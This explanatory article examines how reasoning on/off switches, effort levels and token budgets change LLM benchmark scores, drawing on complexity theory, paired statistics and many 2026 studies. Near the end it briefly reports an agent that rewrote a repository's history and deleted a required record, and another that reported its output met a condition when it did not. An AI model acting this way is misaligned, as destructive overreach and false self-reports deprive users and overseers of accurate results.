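Except for the fixed-precision version, the impossibility results for arithmetic, equations and swaps depend on TC⁰ differing from NC¹, which was still unproved in late 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed it as open whether TC⁰ even differs from P, which contains NC¹. In November, *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (Göller and Manuel, 2026) still treated a separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ as hypothetical. Later that month, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about circuits that add and multiply. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

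A widely believed assumption can be false. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Researchers had based many other results on it, as Fortnow recalled in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). If TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal, the proofs that transformers need written steps for long lists of swaps would fail, except at fixed precision. The proofs that written steps are sufficient would still hold.

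Even if the assumption holds, the theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, while a benchmark has questions of fixed length. Feng and colleagues' theorem shows that a given model fails at some input length, but it doesn't identify that length, which could be far greater than that of any question in the test.

The theorems also describe what some setting of the weights could do, but training may not find those weights. He and colleagues saw this on a set of 60 rearrangements. A fixed-depth method exists for that set, but their models without written steps got only a quarter of the answers right at 128 moves. The team also gave Qwen3 models similar problems in words, with and without reasoning. On lists of just four moves from the hard set, Qwen3-32B scored 62% with reasoning, and no model scored above 3% without it. Scores without reasoning were just as poor on the sets that have a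 fixed-depth method. Circuit theory can't explain why models failed on four moves from those easier sets, so they must have lacked something that training could in principle have supplied.

In the theorems, a model with no written steps answers immediately, but in a reasoning-off run a model may still write 300 tokens of working in its visible answer, which gives it 300 extra passes. The theorems therefore can't be used to calculate how much a reasoning-off score on a particular benchmark understates a model's ability, which has to be measured by experiment. They do give good reason to expect a gap on tasks with many dependent steps, and little or no gap where one pass is enough.

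### One score as a lower bound

Let S(m, c) be the expected score of model m under configuration c, meaning the average over endless repetitions of the same benchmark. In this notation, the ceiling is

ceiling(m) = max S(m, c) over all permitted c

The largest value in a set is at least as large as any member of it. So for any permitted configuration c₀ that someone happened to test,

ceiling(m) ≥ S(m, c₀)

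A benchmark score gives only a lower bound on a model's ceiling. If a model scores 52%, its ceiling is at least 52%, give or take chance, but the ceiling could be anywhere from there to 100%.

Measuring a low score very precisely does not change this. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, failed all 60 of its runs at default effort. If its average success rate at that setting had been above 4.9%, the chance of 60 independent failures would have been less than 5%. The runs therefore put a fairly tight cap on Luna's score at default effort, but its score at maximum effort was far above that cap.

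An invented example shows how two settings compare. A model answers 200 questions once with reasoning off and once with it on:

| | Right with reasoning on | Wrong with reasoning on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with reasoning off | 98 | 6 | 104 |
| Wrong with reasoning off | 44 | 52 | 96 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

The model scores 52% with reasoning off and 71% with it on. The usual standard error of a score p on N questions is √(p(1 − p)/N), which for these 200 questions gives 3.5 percentage points with reasoning off and 3.2 with it on. This formula treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool. If only these 200 questions matter, the remaining uncertainty comes from the randomness of the model's answers and is usually smaller.

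Because both runs used the same questions, the difference in score depends only on the 50 questions where the results disagree. Reasoning gained 44 and lost 6, a net gain of 38 questions, or 19 points. The standard error of the difference is √(50 − 38²/200)/200, or 3.3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gain. A cautious reader would subtract two standard errors from the better score and conclude that the ceiling is probably at least 65%.

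The model solved 148 questions (74%) under at least one setting. Reporting 74% as its score would be a mistake, because it solved only 104 with reasoning off and 142 with reasoning on. Getting 148 would require knowing which answer to keep on each of the 50 questions that only one setting solved. A system that runs both settings and uses a checker to choose between the answers is a separate configuration with two attempts, which the benchmark's rules may or may not permit.

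The figure of 148 is not an upper limit either, since another setting might solve some of the 52 questions that both runs missed. And the six lost questions don't prove that reasoning did harm. Suppose that with reasoning on, the model has a 90% chance of answering each of the 104 questions it got right with reasoning off. It would then lose about ten of them in a typical run, and a different ten in the next. Tests of effort levels do find tasks that models lose at higher effort, but telling a lasting loss from bad luck takes repeated runs.

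### Where the lower bound can mislead

Testers who try many settings and report the best result introduce an upward bias. Suppose ten settings all have a true expected score of 70%, and chance moves each measured score independently with a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the ten measurements will on average be nearly 75%, about 1.5 standard errors too high. That is above every setting's true score, so it may also be above the model's ceiling. Testing more settings increases the bias, and making more attempts at each question reduces it.

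The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of runs and measure it again on new ones, where luck is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. This matters a lot when someone picks the best of twelve prompts whose scores differ by two points, but hardly at all in the 200-question example, where a 19-point gap leaves little doubt about which setting is better.

Leaked answers cause a different problem. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. A model may have trained on thousands of questions of the same type as the test, so that it recognizes a familiar pattern in a problem meant to require reasoning. Or it may have trained on the test questions themselves and can recall the answers. An agent that searches for longer may also find a published fix.

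In all these cases the model did get the score, so the score is still a valid lower bound on what it can get on that benchmark. But it may be a much weaker measure of the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Suppose 30 of the 200 questions had leaked and the model recalled all 30 answers. It then got 112 of the other 170 right, which is 66% rather than the overall 71%. Nwadike and colleagues point to one countermeasure, which is to replace a fixed set of questions with many controlled variants, so that memorised answers help less.

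### What would count as evidence for a ceiling

To argue that a model can't do much better, a tester needs to show that its score stops rising with higher effort levels, larger budgets, better prompts, more useful tools and, where the rules allow it, more attempts with a way to choose among them. If the score levels off under all of these, the case is reasonably strong. Some agents' scores level off as their token budgets grow, but this doesn't show whether the other changes would raise them.

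The tester also has to check token counts to see whether the model used its budget. If a model stops after 20,000 tokens whatever its budget, its scores with budgets of 50,000 and 200,000 tokens will be the same, and the flat line reflects only the model's stopping point.

An apparent plateau may also be a steady rise that is too small at each step for the test to detect. Suppose a score truly rises by 2 points each time the budget doubles. On 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between neighbouring budgets could easily be 3 points, so each step would look like no change. Five doublings add 10 points, which the same test would probably detect. Comparing scores across the whole range of budgets is therefore safer than stopping at the first step without a clear gain.

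Evidence of this kind supports a limited claim, such as "none of the 14 configurations we tried beats 71% by more than 4 points". A firmer upper limit must come from a fact about the task. The circuit theorems are such facts, but they limit only answers given without written reasoning, so they can't cap a model that is allowed to reason in writing. Simpler facts can sometimes set a cap that holds at any reasoning setting. For example, if 20 of the 200 questions depend on a picture that the harness never sends, and the model has no other way to find the answers, it can only guess on those 20.

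## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off

The theorems give good reason to expect a gap between reasoning-off and reasoning-on scores, but measuring it takes an experiment. Researchers usually give one model the same questions twice, once with reasoning off and once with it on. Because both runs use the same weights, differences in training can't explain the result, as they might in a comparison of DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

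### Multiple-choice questions

*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) used ten sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, physics and industrial sensors. Each model answered each question once, at temperature zero, and was told to give only the letter of the answer. The team allowed 4,096 tokens for the answer and added the thinking budget on top (1,024 tokens for low and 8,192 for medium), so a larger budget never reduced the room for the answer.

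They also checked their logs to see whether turning reasoning off had worked. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced no reasoning tokens on any question. GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions, using an average of 1,369 tokens on each. Gemini 2.5 Pro has no off setting.

| Model | Off | Low | Medium | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.20% | 73.37% | 73.94% | 4,348 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.11% | 68.11% | 70.22% | 3,569 |
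| GPT-5 | 56.16%, with some reasoning | 72.54% | 73.02% | 4,348 |

Going from off to medium added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4, about six times the 2.10 points it added for Sonnet 4, so the gain measured on GPT-5.4 cannot be used to correct another model's reasoning-off score. The setting also changed the ranking. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored below Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that got 63.55% without reasoning. At medium, GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the 18 configurations that the team ran on all ten sets.

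Raising the budget eightfold from low to medium added only 0.48 to 2.10 points for the four models tested at both levels. But at medium, the models used on average only 7% to 20% of their budget. The cap probably made no difference on most questions, so the small gain is weak evidence of what longer reasoning would have achieved.

The prompt asked only for a letter, so in the reasoning-off runs the models also couldn't work through the question in their visible answers. In another of the team's experiments, five prompts that asked for some kind of reasoning were tested on eight models without a thinking phase in use, mostly from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families. The prompts raised the average score from 48.27% to between 52.19% and 52.96%. On four open models that were already reasoning, they changed the average by at most 0.51 points. Visible working can evidently provide some of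 the benefit of a thinking phase. The team did not try these prompts on GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, and its 12.74-point gain might well have been smaller if it had been able to write out its steps in the off run.

### Pointing at the right place on a screen

An agent that operates a computer has to know where to click. Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *PointerBench*, tested this with 1,500 screenshots, divided equally among spreadsheets, text documents and professional applications. Each comes with an instruction, such as to resize a column or place the cursor between two letters, and the model must return the coordinates of a point or a box. They ran six models at different reasoning settings, and five of the six had an off setting:

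| Model | Off | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7% | 66.9% | 72.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.8% | Not offered | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 1.8% | Not offered | 1.5% |

At low effort, Luna got 337 screenshots right that it had got wrong with reasoning off, and got 49 wrong that it had got right. Sol gained 199 and lost 52. Sonnet 4.6 gained only 22 and lost 49, and chance would produce a split that uneven in only about two of a thousand tests. Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5 points higher at medium effort than with reasoning off, but comparing only off and low would give good statistical evidence that reasoning makes it worse at this task. The ranking of the three models also changes with the setting. With reasoning off, Sonnet 4.6 comes first and Luna last by a wide margin, while at medium Sol leads and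 Luna is slightly ahead of Sonnet 4.6.

Qwen's result was flat mainly because the model used the wrong coordinate scale. The prompt asked for pixel coordinates on a screen 1,024 pixels wide and 768 high, but Qwen3.6 Flash mostly answered on a scale from 0 to 1,000. When Sacco and colleagues converted its medium-effort answers to the requested scale, its score rose from 1.5% to 31.9%. The same conversion raised the score of a larger Qwen model, Qwen3.8 Max, from 2.8% to 55.4%. If a model gives nearly every answer in the wrong format, reasoning could make its answers considerably more accurate without raising the official score.

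The marking rule can also distort a comparison of prompts. In *ReasonLab*, some prompts led models to work through practice questions before the real one, writing an answer to each in the same format. If the software had read the first answer instead of the last, the score for one of those prompts would have changed by more than 30 points. Preet and colleagues found no effect of reasoning close to that large.

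### Recalling simple facts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning produced large gains on factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book. Complexity theory gives no obvious reason for this, because the model either has the fact in its weights or doesn't, and there is nothing to work out. They took 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B answer every question 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with it on, all without web search.

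Reasoning raised pass@1 on both sets for all three models, and the gain in pass@k often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. With reasoning off, the models did not catch up in 100 attempts. They should catch up with enough attempts if reasoning only makes already likely answers more likely.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not state directly, compared with only about 5% to 15% of facts they had not stored. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. The paper also tested whether reasoning helps by producing a greater variety of guesses, some of which turn out to be right, and ruled this out as the main cause for models trained to reason. So a reasoning-off score on a factual benchmark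 can miss a good deal of what a model knows.

Breaking a hard question into easier ones does not explain the gains either. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more with the others. They proposed two other mechanisms and tested both on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first is extra computation. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. To check whether the model did better merely because it was in its reasoning mode, they also tried the sentence just once. The repeated version scored consistently higher, so the added length helped.

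Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions, so meaningless filler gave most of the benefit of reasoning on a single attempt. The gap widened when the model had many attempts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens, then shrank steadily up to 16,000. This is compatible with the theory that filler adds parallel work but no further steps.

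The second mechanism, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming, is that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, but listed the kings in order and got the answer right with reasoning on. The team then gave the model the facts from that reasoning, without the statement that revealed the answer, and kept reasoning off. The model again got the answer right, but it failed when given meaningless text of similar length instead.

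They repeated this for all the questions, removing any fact that linked either the correct answer or the model's own answer to the question. The remaining facts still helped much more than meaningless text did. A stricter version that removed every mention of the correct answer gave smaller gains but still clearly beat the meaningless text. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with a bare list of facts worked as well as the full reasoning and used far fewer tokens.

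A model can write down false facts while reasoning, and its answers are less often right when it does. Gekhman and colleagues had another copy of Gemini check each fact with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, which would exaggerate these gaps, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared different attempts at the same question. In a simulation, picking only attempts with correct facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. A real system would need the fact-checker to achieve these gains.

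Turning reasoning on may not be enough to get the best recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia and search-engine questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction improved recall, though the same models don't need it for maths or coding. Ma and Hewitt conclude that, by default, the models do not reason about stored facts as well as they can. Developers have mostly trained them to reason on maths, code and tool use, and the habits that work there may not be the best for remembering facts.

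### Reading a picture

Reasoning seems to help much less when the difficulty is visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning produced far smaller gains there than on text and symbols.

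The test consists of questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. It therefore concentrates on known weaknesses, and the 73% is a poor measure of how often models misread pictures in general. The difference in the effect of reasoning is more informative. A plausible explanation is that written steps build on what the model has already made out in the picture. If it mistakes a blue letter for a green one, it can reason at length and still answer "green".

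*PointerBench* also uses pictures, and there reasoning helped Luna a great deal. At low effort, Luna gained 28.8 points on screenshots of spreadsheets, 18.2 on text documents and 10.6 on professional applications. Sol's smallest gain, 4.0 points, was also on professional applications. This may be because written steps can help a model count along a grid, for example to find the cell a certain number of rows and columns from another. They probably help less with knowing what an icon means, and most of the leading models' failures on professional applications involve recognising the right icon.

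### Reasoning in the answer, and reasoning cut short

Many developers market "instruct" models as answering directly, without a long thinking phase. Marie (2026), in *Disable "Thinking," Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, found that several recent ones reason at length anyway. Given an AIME problem, they write thousands of tokens of questions, hesitations and failed attempts in the visible answer. Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the first version of Qwen3 did with thinking off. Marie attributes much of this kind of progress to longer answers. Some of the difference comes from new training, since these are different models, but part of what that training taught may have been to write more.

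Marie created AIME-Instruct, which keeps the AIME problems but adds a new prompt and rules meant to prevent hidden reasoning. Marie ran recent instruct models with several token limits and with no limit, alongside older models such as Llama 3.1 8B and early Qwen3 models with thinking turned off. Many of the recent models needed a lot of tokens to solve the problems, and the number varied widely between models. Two models can therefore have the same "non-thinking" score of 50% even though one wrote ten times as much as the other. Marie recommends reporting token counts alongside accuracy.

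A thinking phase can also be too short to help. In its developers' tests, Skywork-R1V3, an open model from 2025 that reasons about images, scored 68.9% without thinking. With thinking on, it scored 61.6% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 76.0% with a limit of 16,000. The 1,024-token limit presumably cut off much of its reasoning. Turning thinking on therefore lowered the score by 7.3 points at the smaller limit and raised it by 7.1 points at the larger one.

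"Reasoning on" is as vague a label as "reasoning off" because it doesn't specify the effort level. In *ReasonLab*, Sonnet 4 gained nothing from thinking at low effort, although it used an average of 406 reasoning tokens per question. It gained about two points at medium effort. Reporting only one of these comparisons as "the effect of reasoning" would hide that the gain depended on the effort level.

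### Getting more out of a model with reasoning off

A single reasoning-off score can be well below the model's best with reasoning off, and taking more attempts is one way to improve it. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) used a version of DeepSeek-R1 that normally reasons at length, and inserted a short, ready-made thinking phase before its answer, stating that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to its solution. On a set of competition maths problems with a limit of 700 tokens each, it scored 51.3% this way and 28.9% with its normal reasoning, which rarely finished within that limit.

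With larger token limits, normal reasoning did better on a single attempt, but the shortened version became more competitive in pass@k as k increased. Since a computer can generate many short answers at once, the researchers also generated a batch and chose one answer, using a checker where the task had one and the model's own confidence where it didn't. This gave results comparable to normal reasoning with much less waiting. The 700-token result also depends on what counts as reasoning, because the shortened version left out only the exploratory phase and still included a step-by-step solution.

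The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used a much stricter test, in which the model must answer immediately, without writing any steps. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) reported in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that in such conditions two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did equally well with and without filler text on common question-answering and maths benchmarks. They warned that this might not hold for larger models.

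*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition problems, with filler between each problem and its answer, such as the word "Filler" followed by the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Accuracy rose from 45% to 51%, far more than chance would explain. Repeating the problem several times also helped. The original prompt also explained what the filler was for, so some readers wondered whether the model was just responding to the change in the prompt. Greenblatt removed the explanation and still got 50.4%, so its wording can't account for much of the gain.

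Preet and colleagues also tried repeating the question, but it did not help. Their eight models without reasoning averaged 47.12% when the question was repeated and 48.27% when it was not. These models were mostly weaker than Opus 4.5, and the test used multiple-choice questions on many subjects rather than maths problems. Either difference could explain the contrast, and no experiment has separated them. A tester can't assume that a trick that raises one model's reasoning-off score will work on another.

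### How long a problem a model can solve without writing

A percentage on a fixed set of problems is hard to compare across years, because newer models eventually solve nearly all of it. Greenblatt therefore borrowed a measure called the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues had introduced for software agents. It relates a model's success to how long each problem takes a person. In simplified form, the method fits the curve

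P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β controls how quickly success falls as problems get longer. The horizon h is the length of problem at which the model succeeds half the time, since setting t equal to h gives 1/2.

In Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, models answered easy maths problems with no chain of thought ("CoT" in the title). Opus 4.5 had a time horizon, measured by how long the problems take people, of about three and a half minutes, and the best models' horizons had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times are a weak point because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical AIME participant would take instead of timing people. If those estimates are all too high by the same factor, the horizon is too high by that factor, but the doubling time is unchanged.

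In 2026, a larger study, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, applied the method to 43 benchmarks in several domains. Horizons without written reasoning doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the domain. The overall trend held when the team used only problems with measured human times. For software agents that could reason in writing, Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 182 days, about half Redwood's overall figure. At those rates, two years would multiply the horizon by about 16 with written reasoning and by about 4 without.

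Redwood Research says the two trends split after GPT-4 because most later progress came from written reasoning. The two studies used different tasks as well as different conditions, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Some of Redwood's benchmarks also test factual recall, for which the time a person needs is a less natural measure. But if Redwood's explanation is broadly right, scores without written reasoning understate newer models' abilities more than older models', and a chart of those scores would make AI progress look much slower than it has been.

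### What else changes with the switch

When the weights and questions stay the same and the difference in scores is too large for chance, the change of configuration caused it. But testers often change more than the thinking phase. *PointerBench* allowed replies of up to 512 tokens with reasoning off and 2,048 with it on. The lower limit probably had little effect on the runs with reasoning off, because the answer was just a few coordinates. The token limit may have affected the low-effort runs, in which it covered both reasoning and answer. Sacco and colleagues did not retry replies that ran out of tokens, which could account for part of Sonnet 4.6's loss.

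Sampling settings can change along with the reasoning setting. *Thinking to Recall* followed Alibaba's recommendations for Qwen3-32B and used a temperature of 0.6 with reasoning on and 0.7 with it off. It also limited the model to the most likely words that together made up 95% of the probability with reasoning on, but only 80% with it off. The narrower choice may have made the model's 100 reasoning-off answers more alike, which would lower pass@100 even if reasoning had no effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the same sampling settings in both modes and still gained from reasoning, so sampling can't be the whole explanation, but it may partly explain why Qwen's gain was the largest.

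An additional run can separate such effects. In the earlier 200-question example, the model scored 52% with reasoning off and 71% with it on. Suppose the tester had also raised the token limit from 1,000 to 8,000 between the two runs, and a third run with reasoning off and the higher limit scored 58%. Then 6 of the 19 points came from the higher limit, perhaps because the model had more tokens for visible working, and 13 came from turning on the thinking phase at that limit. A fourth run, with reasoning on and the old limit, would show the effect of the thinking phase when tokens are scarce. As with Skywork-R1V3, the score might fall below 52%, which would mean the thinking phase helps only when it has enough tokens.

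Outside testers can't match the sampling exactly on OpenAI's recent models, which don't accept a temperature setting while reasoning. Even a perfectly matched pair of runs doesn't show why reasoning helped. To show that extra computation and recalled facts both contributed, Gekhman and colleagues had to replace the reasoning with filler and with lists of facts. Someone choosing a setting for a certain task doesn't need to separate these causes, as long as the test uses the same limits and sampling as the real work.

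## Experiments that vary the effort level

With reasoning on, the tester still has to choose an effort level, usually from three to six options. In an effort experiment, the tester keeps the model, tasks and harness the same and changes only that level. Some models score much higher at a higher level, others gain nothing, and a few score lower. A higher level can also change how an agent approaches a task.

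### Gains over low and default effort

Kryukov and colleagues gave each model 20 requests for new features in a web application, with three runs per request. They ran the models first at default effort and then at the highest level each provider offers. These are the results for eight of the models, with the bill for all 60 runs:

| Model | Default effort | Highest effort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
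| GPT-6 Astra | 35% (medium) | 53% (max) | $150, then $398 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% (high) | 32% (max) | $548, then $1,146 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% (medium) | 23% (high) | $175, then $191 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% (high) | 32% (max) | $591, then $902 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% (medium) | 28% (max) | $45, then $221 |
| Grok 4.6 | 15% (high) | 17% (xhigh) | $254, then $395 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 10% (medium) | 20% (max) | $158, then $782 |
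| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% (medium) | 27% (max) | $1.69, then $29 |

At default effort, Luna took 19 steps and 3 minutes per run. At max effort, it took 90 steps and 19 minutes, and ran the application's tests five times as often. It finished only three runs behind Fable 5.1, at about a fortieth of the price. Fable's typical run took twice as long at max effort as at its default, but Fable failed the same tickets on the same check.

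The amount of reasoning added by the top effort level varies widely by provider. For OpenAI's models, it multiplied the reasoning tokens per step by three to eight. It added about 60% for Claude Opus, 25% for Grok and just 3% for Gemini. Gemini's lower score is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning. The three runs it lost were on tickets it had solved in two of three attempts at medium effort, so bad luck is a likely explanation.

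Sixty runs are also too few to detect small changes. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between two scores in the table would typically be about 8 points. Luna's gain is far larger than chance would explain and Astra's is about two standard errors, but chance could explain any of the others.

Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, tested Astra with many more runs. They gave it 45 audit workpapers to complete, which are spreadsheets where auditors record their checks of a company's accounts. It attempted each one eight times at each of five levels:

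| Effort | Workpapers passed | Criteria met | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 23.61% | 85.71% | $1.32 |
| Medium | 43.61% | 90.95% | $2.96 |
| High | 55.00% | 92.71% | $3.97 |
| Xhigh | 59.44% | 94.16% | $4.49 |
| Max | 71.11% | 95.83% | $8.27 |

Raising the effort level from low to high more than doubled the pass rate and tripled the cost. Max effort added another 16 percentage points at about twice the cost of high.

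The marking rule partly explains such large gains. A workpaper passes only if it meets every applicable criterion, of which there are about ten on average. If a workpaper had ten independent criteria, meeting each one 85.7% of the time would give a pass rate of 0.857¹⁰, or 21%, while meeting each one 95.8% of the time would give 65%. Astra's actual pass rates at low and max effort were close to these figures. When a benchmark marks long tasks as all or nothing, a ten-point gain in accuracy on each criterion can triple the pass rate.

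In the main comparison of eleven models, Huang and colleagues ran ten at medium effort and one at high. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 69.17%, and Astra came fifth with 43.61%. Astra's score at max effort is higher than any in that comparison, but they did not run Opus 5.5 above medium, so these results don't show which of the two would lead if each ran at its best effort level.

### Eight models on four benchmarks

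Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these experiments, testing eight models on four benchmarks in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* Two of the benchmarks consist of questions that a model answers in a single call: 30 problems from AIME 2026, with ten attempts each, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, with four attempts each. The other two test agents on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 software problems from SWE-Bench Pro. The team could afford only one run of each agent task at each effort level. Because of the price, it also left out max effort for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the highest level tested for them was xhigh.

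| Model and benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AIME | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AIME | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, AIME | 79.7% | 72.3% | 86.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
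| Kimi K3, Terminal-Bench | Not offered | 77.5% | Not offered | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| Inkling, Terminal-Bench | 42.7% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 36.0% | 37.1% |

On AIME, seven of the eight models achieved or tied their best score at the highest effort level tested. The three GPT-5.6 models made most of their gains between the "none" and "low" settings. Sol had almost no room to improve after that, so its scores level off more because the test is easy than because the model has reached its limit.

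Sonnet 5 scored lower at low effort than with thinking off on both AIME and GPQA, but both thinking and effort changed between those runs. For "none", the team disabled thinking and apparently did not set an effort level, so Anthropic's default would have applied to the visible answer. For "low", the team turned thinking on and set effort to low, which affects everything Claude writes, including the visible answer. Sonnet 5 may well have written more of its working in the visible answer when thinking was off. A run with thinking off and effort set to low would separate the two effects.

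The agent results are less regular. Kimi K3, which runs at max by default, solved 72 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 65 at max. Inkling did best with reasoning off. But each task was run only once, so the 95% intervals for these scores are nearly 20 points wide.

### Tasks lost at higher effort

A model may fail some tasks that it solved at a lower effort level, even when its average score rises with effort. On GPQA, Inkling solved 21 questions at medium effort that it had missed at low, and missed 5 that it had solved at low, for a net gain of 16. A question counted as solved if any of the four attempts was right. On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed at least one task at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest.

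It is easy to read too much into such losses. Sol solved 76 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high and 73 at xhigh. It solved 68 at both levels and 8 at neither, lost 8 in going from high to xhigh, and gained 5. Only the 13 tasks with different results can show which level was better. If effort made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5, in either direction, is

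p = 2 × [C(13,0) + C(13,1) + … + C(13,5)] / 2¹³ = 2 × 2,380 / 8,192 ≈ 0.58

This is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. A split this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time, so the fall from 76 to 73 is no evidence that xhigh is worse. With 13 differing results, the probability falls below 5% only when the split is at least 11 to 2.

The result doesn't show that the two levels are equally good either. The difference is −3.4 points with a standard error of about 4, so the true effect of moving to xhigh could plausibly range from a loss of 11 points to a gain of nearly 5. Detecting a three-point change would require many more tasks or repeated runs.

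Sun and colleagues therefore call these cases "observed reversals" rather than systematic decreases. They also checked another benchmark, DeepSWE, whose developers had released four runs of each of 113 long software tasks at every effort level. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four times at the higher one. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 going from high to xhigh.

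A model can fail a task four times in a row by chance. If it has a 25% chance of solving the task at either effort level, it has a 68% chance of at least one success in four runs at the lower level and a 32% chance of four failures at the higher one. It will therefore appear to lose the task at the higher level about 22% of the time. Sonnet 5's 12 losses and 7 gains could also be due to chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 36% of the time if losses and gains were equally likely. Sun and colleagues found that reversals in the repeated runs occurred about as often as chance would predict.

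Some individual failures have a visible cause. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to clean up a code repository. At max effort, it also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a record that the marking software required. At lower effort, it left the history alone and passed. In another task, Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical condition, but the output failed the marking software's check. These cases show how extra work can cause a failure, but they don't establish how often this happens.

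### Longer runs and higher bills

Sun and colleagues measured wasted effort on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where higher effort cannot add successes. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost on these tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh.

Much of the increase came from longer runs, because an agent usually resends the run's history to the model with every call. If each call adds about the same amount of text, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Sol went from an average of 14.7 calls to 28.4, which would multiply its input by about 3.7. Its input charges rose by a factor of about 3.5, from $0.17 to $0.60.

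At higher effort, the agents also checked their own work more. The team used Sonnet 5 to label each action in a sample of runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models made more checks at their highest effort level, both on tasks they passed at their lowest and highest levels and on tasks they failed at both. So more checking is a poor sign that a model has solved a problem.

Turning reasoning off can make runs more expensive. On tasks that Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs with reasoning off cost 4.58 times as much. They had no charges for reasoning tokens, but input charges rose from $0.0021 to $0.0258. An agent without a thinking phase can still work through a problem by writing notes, running commands and reading the results between calls.

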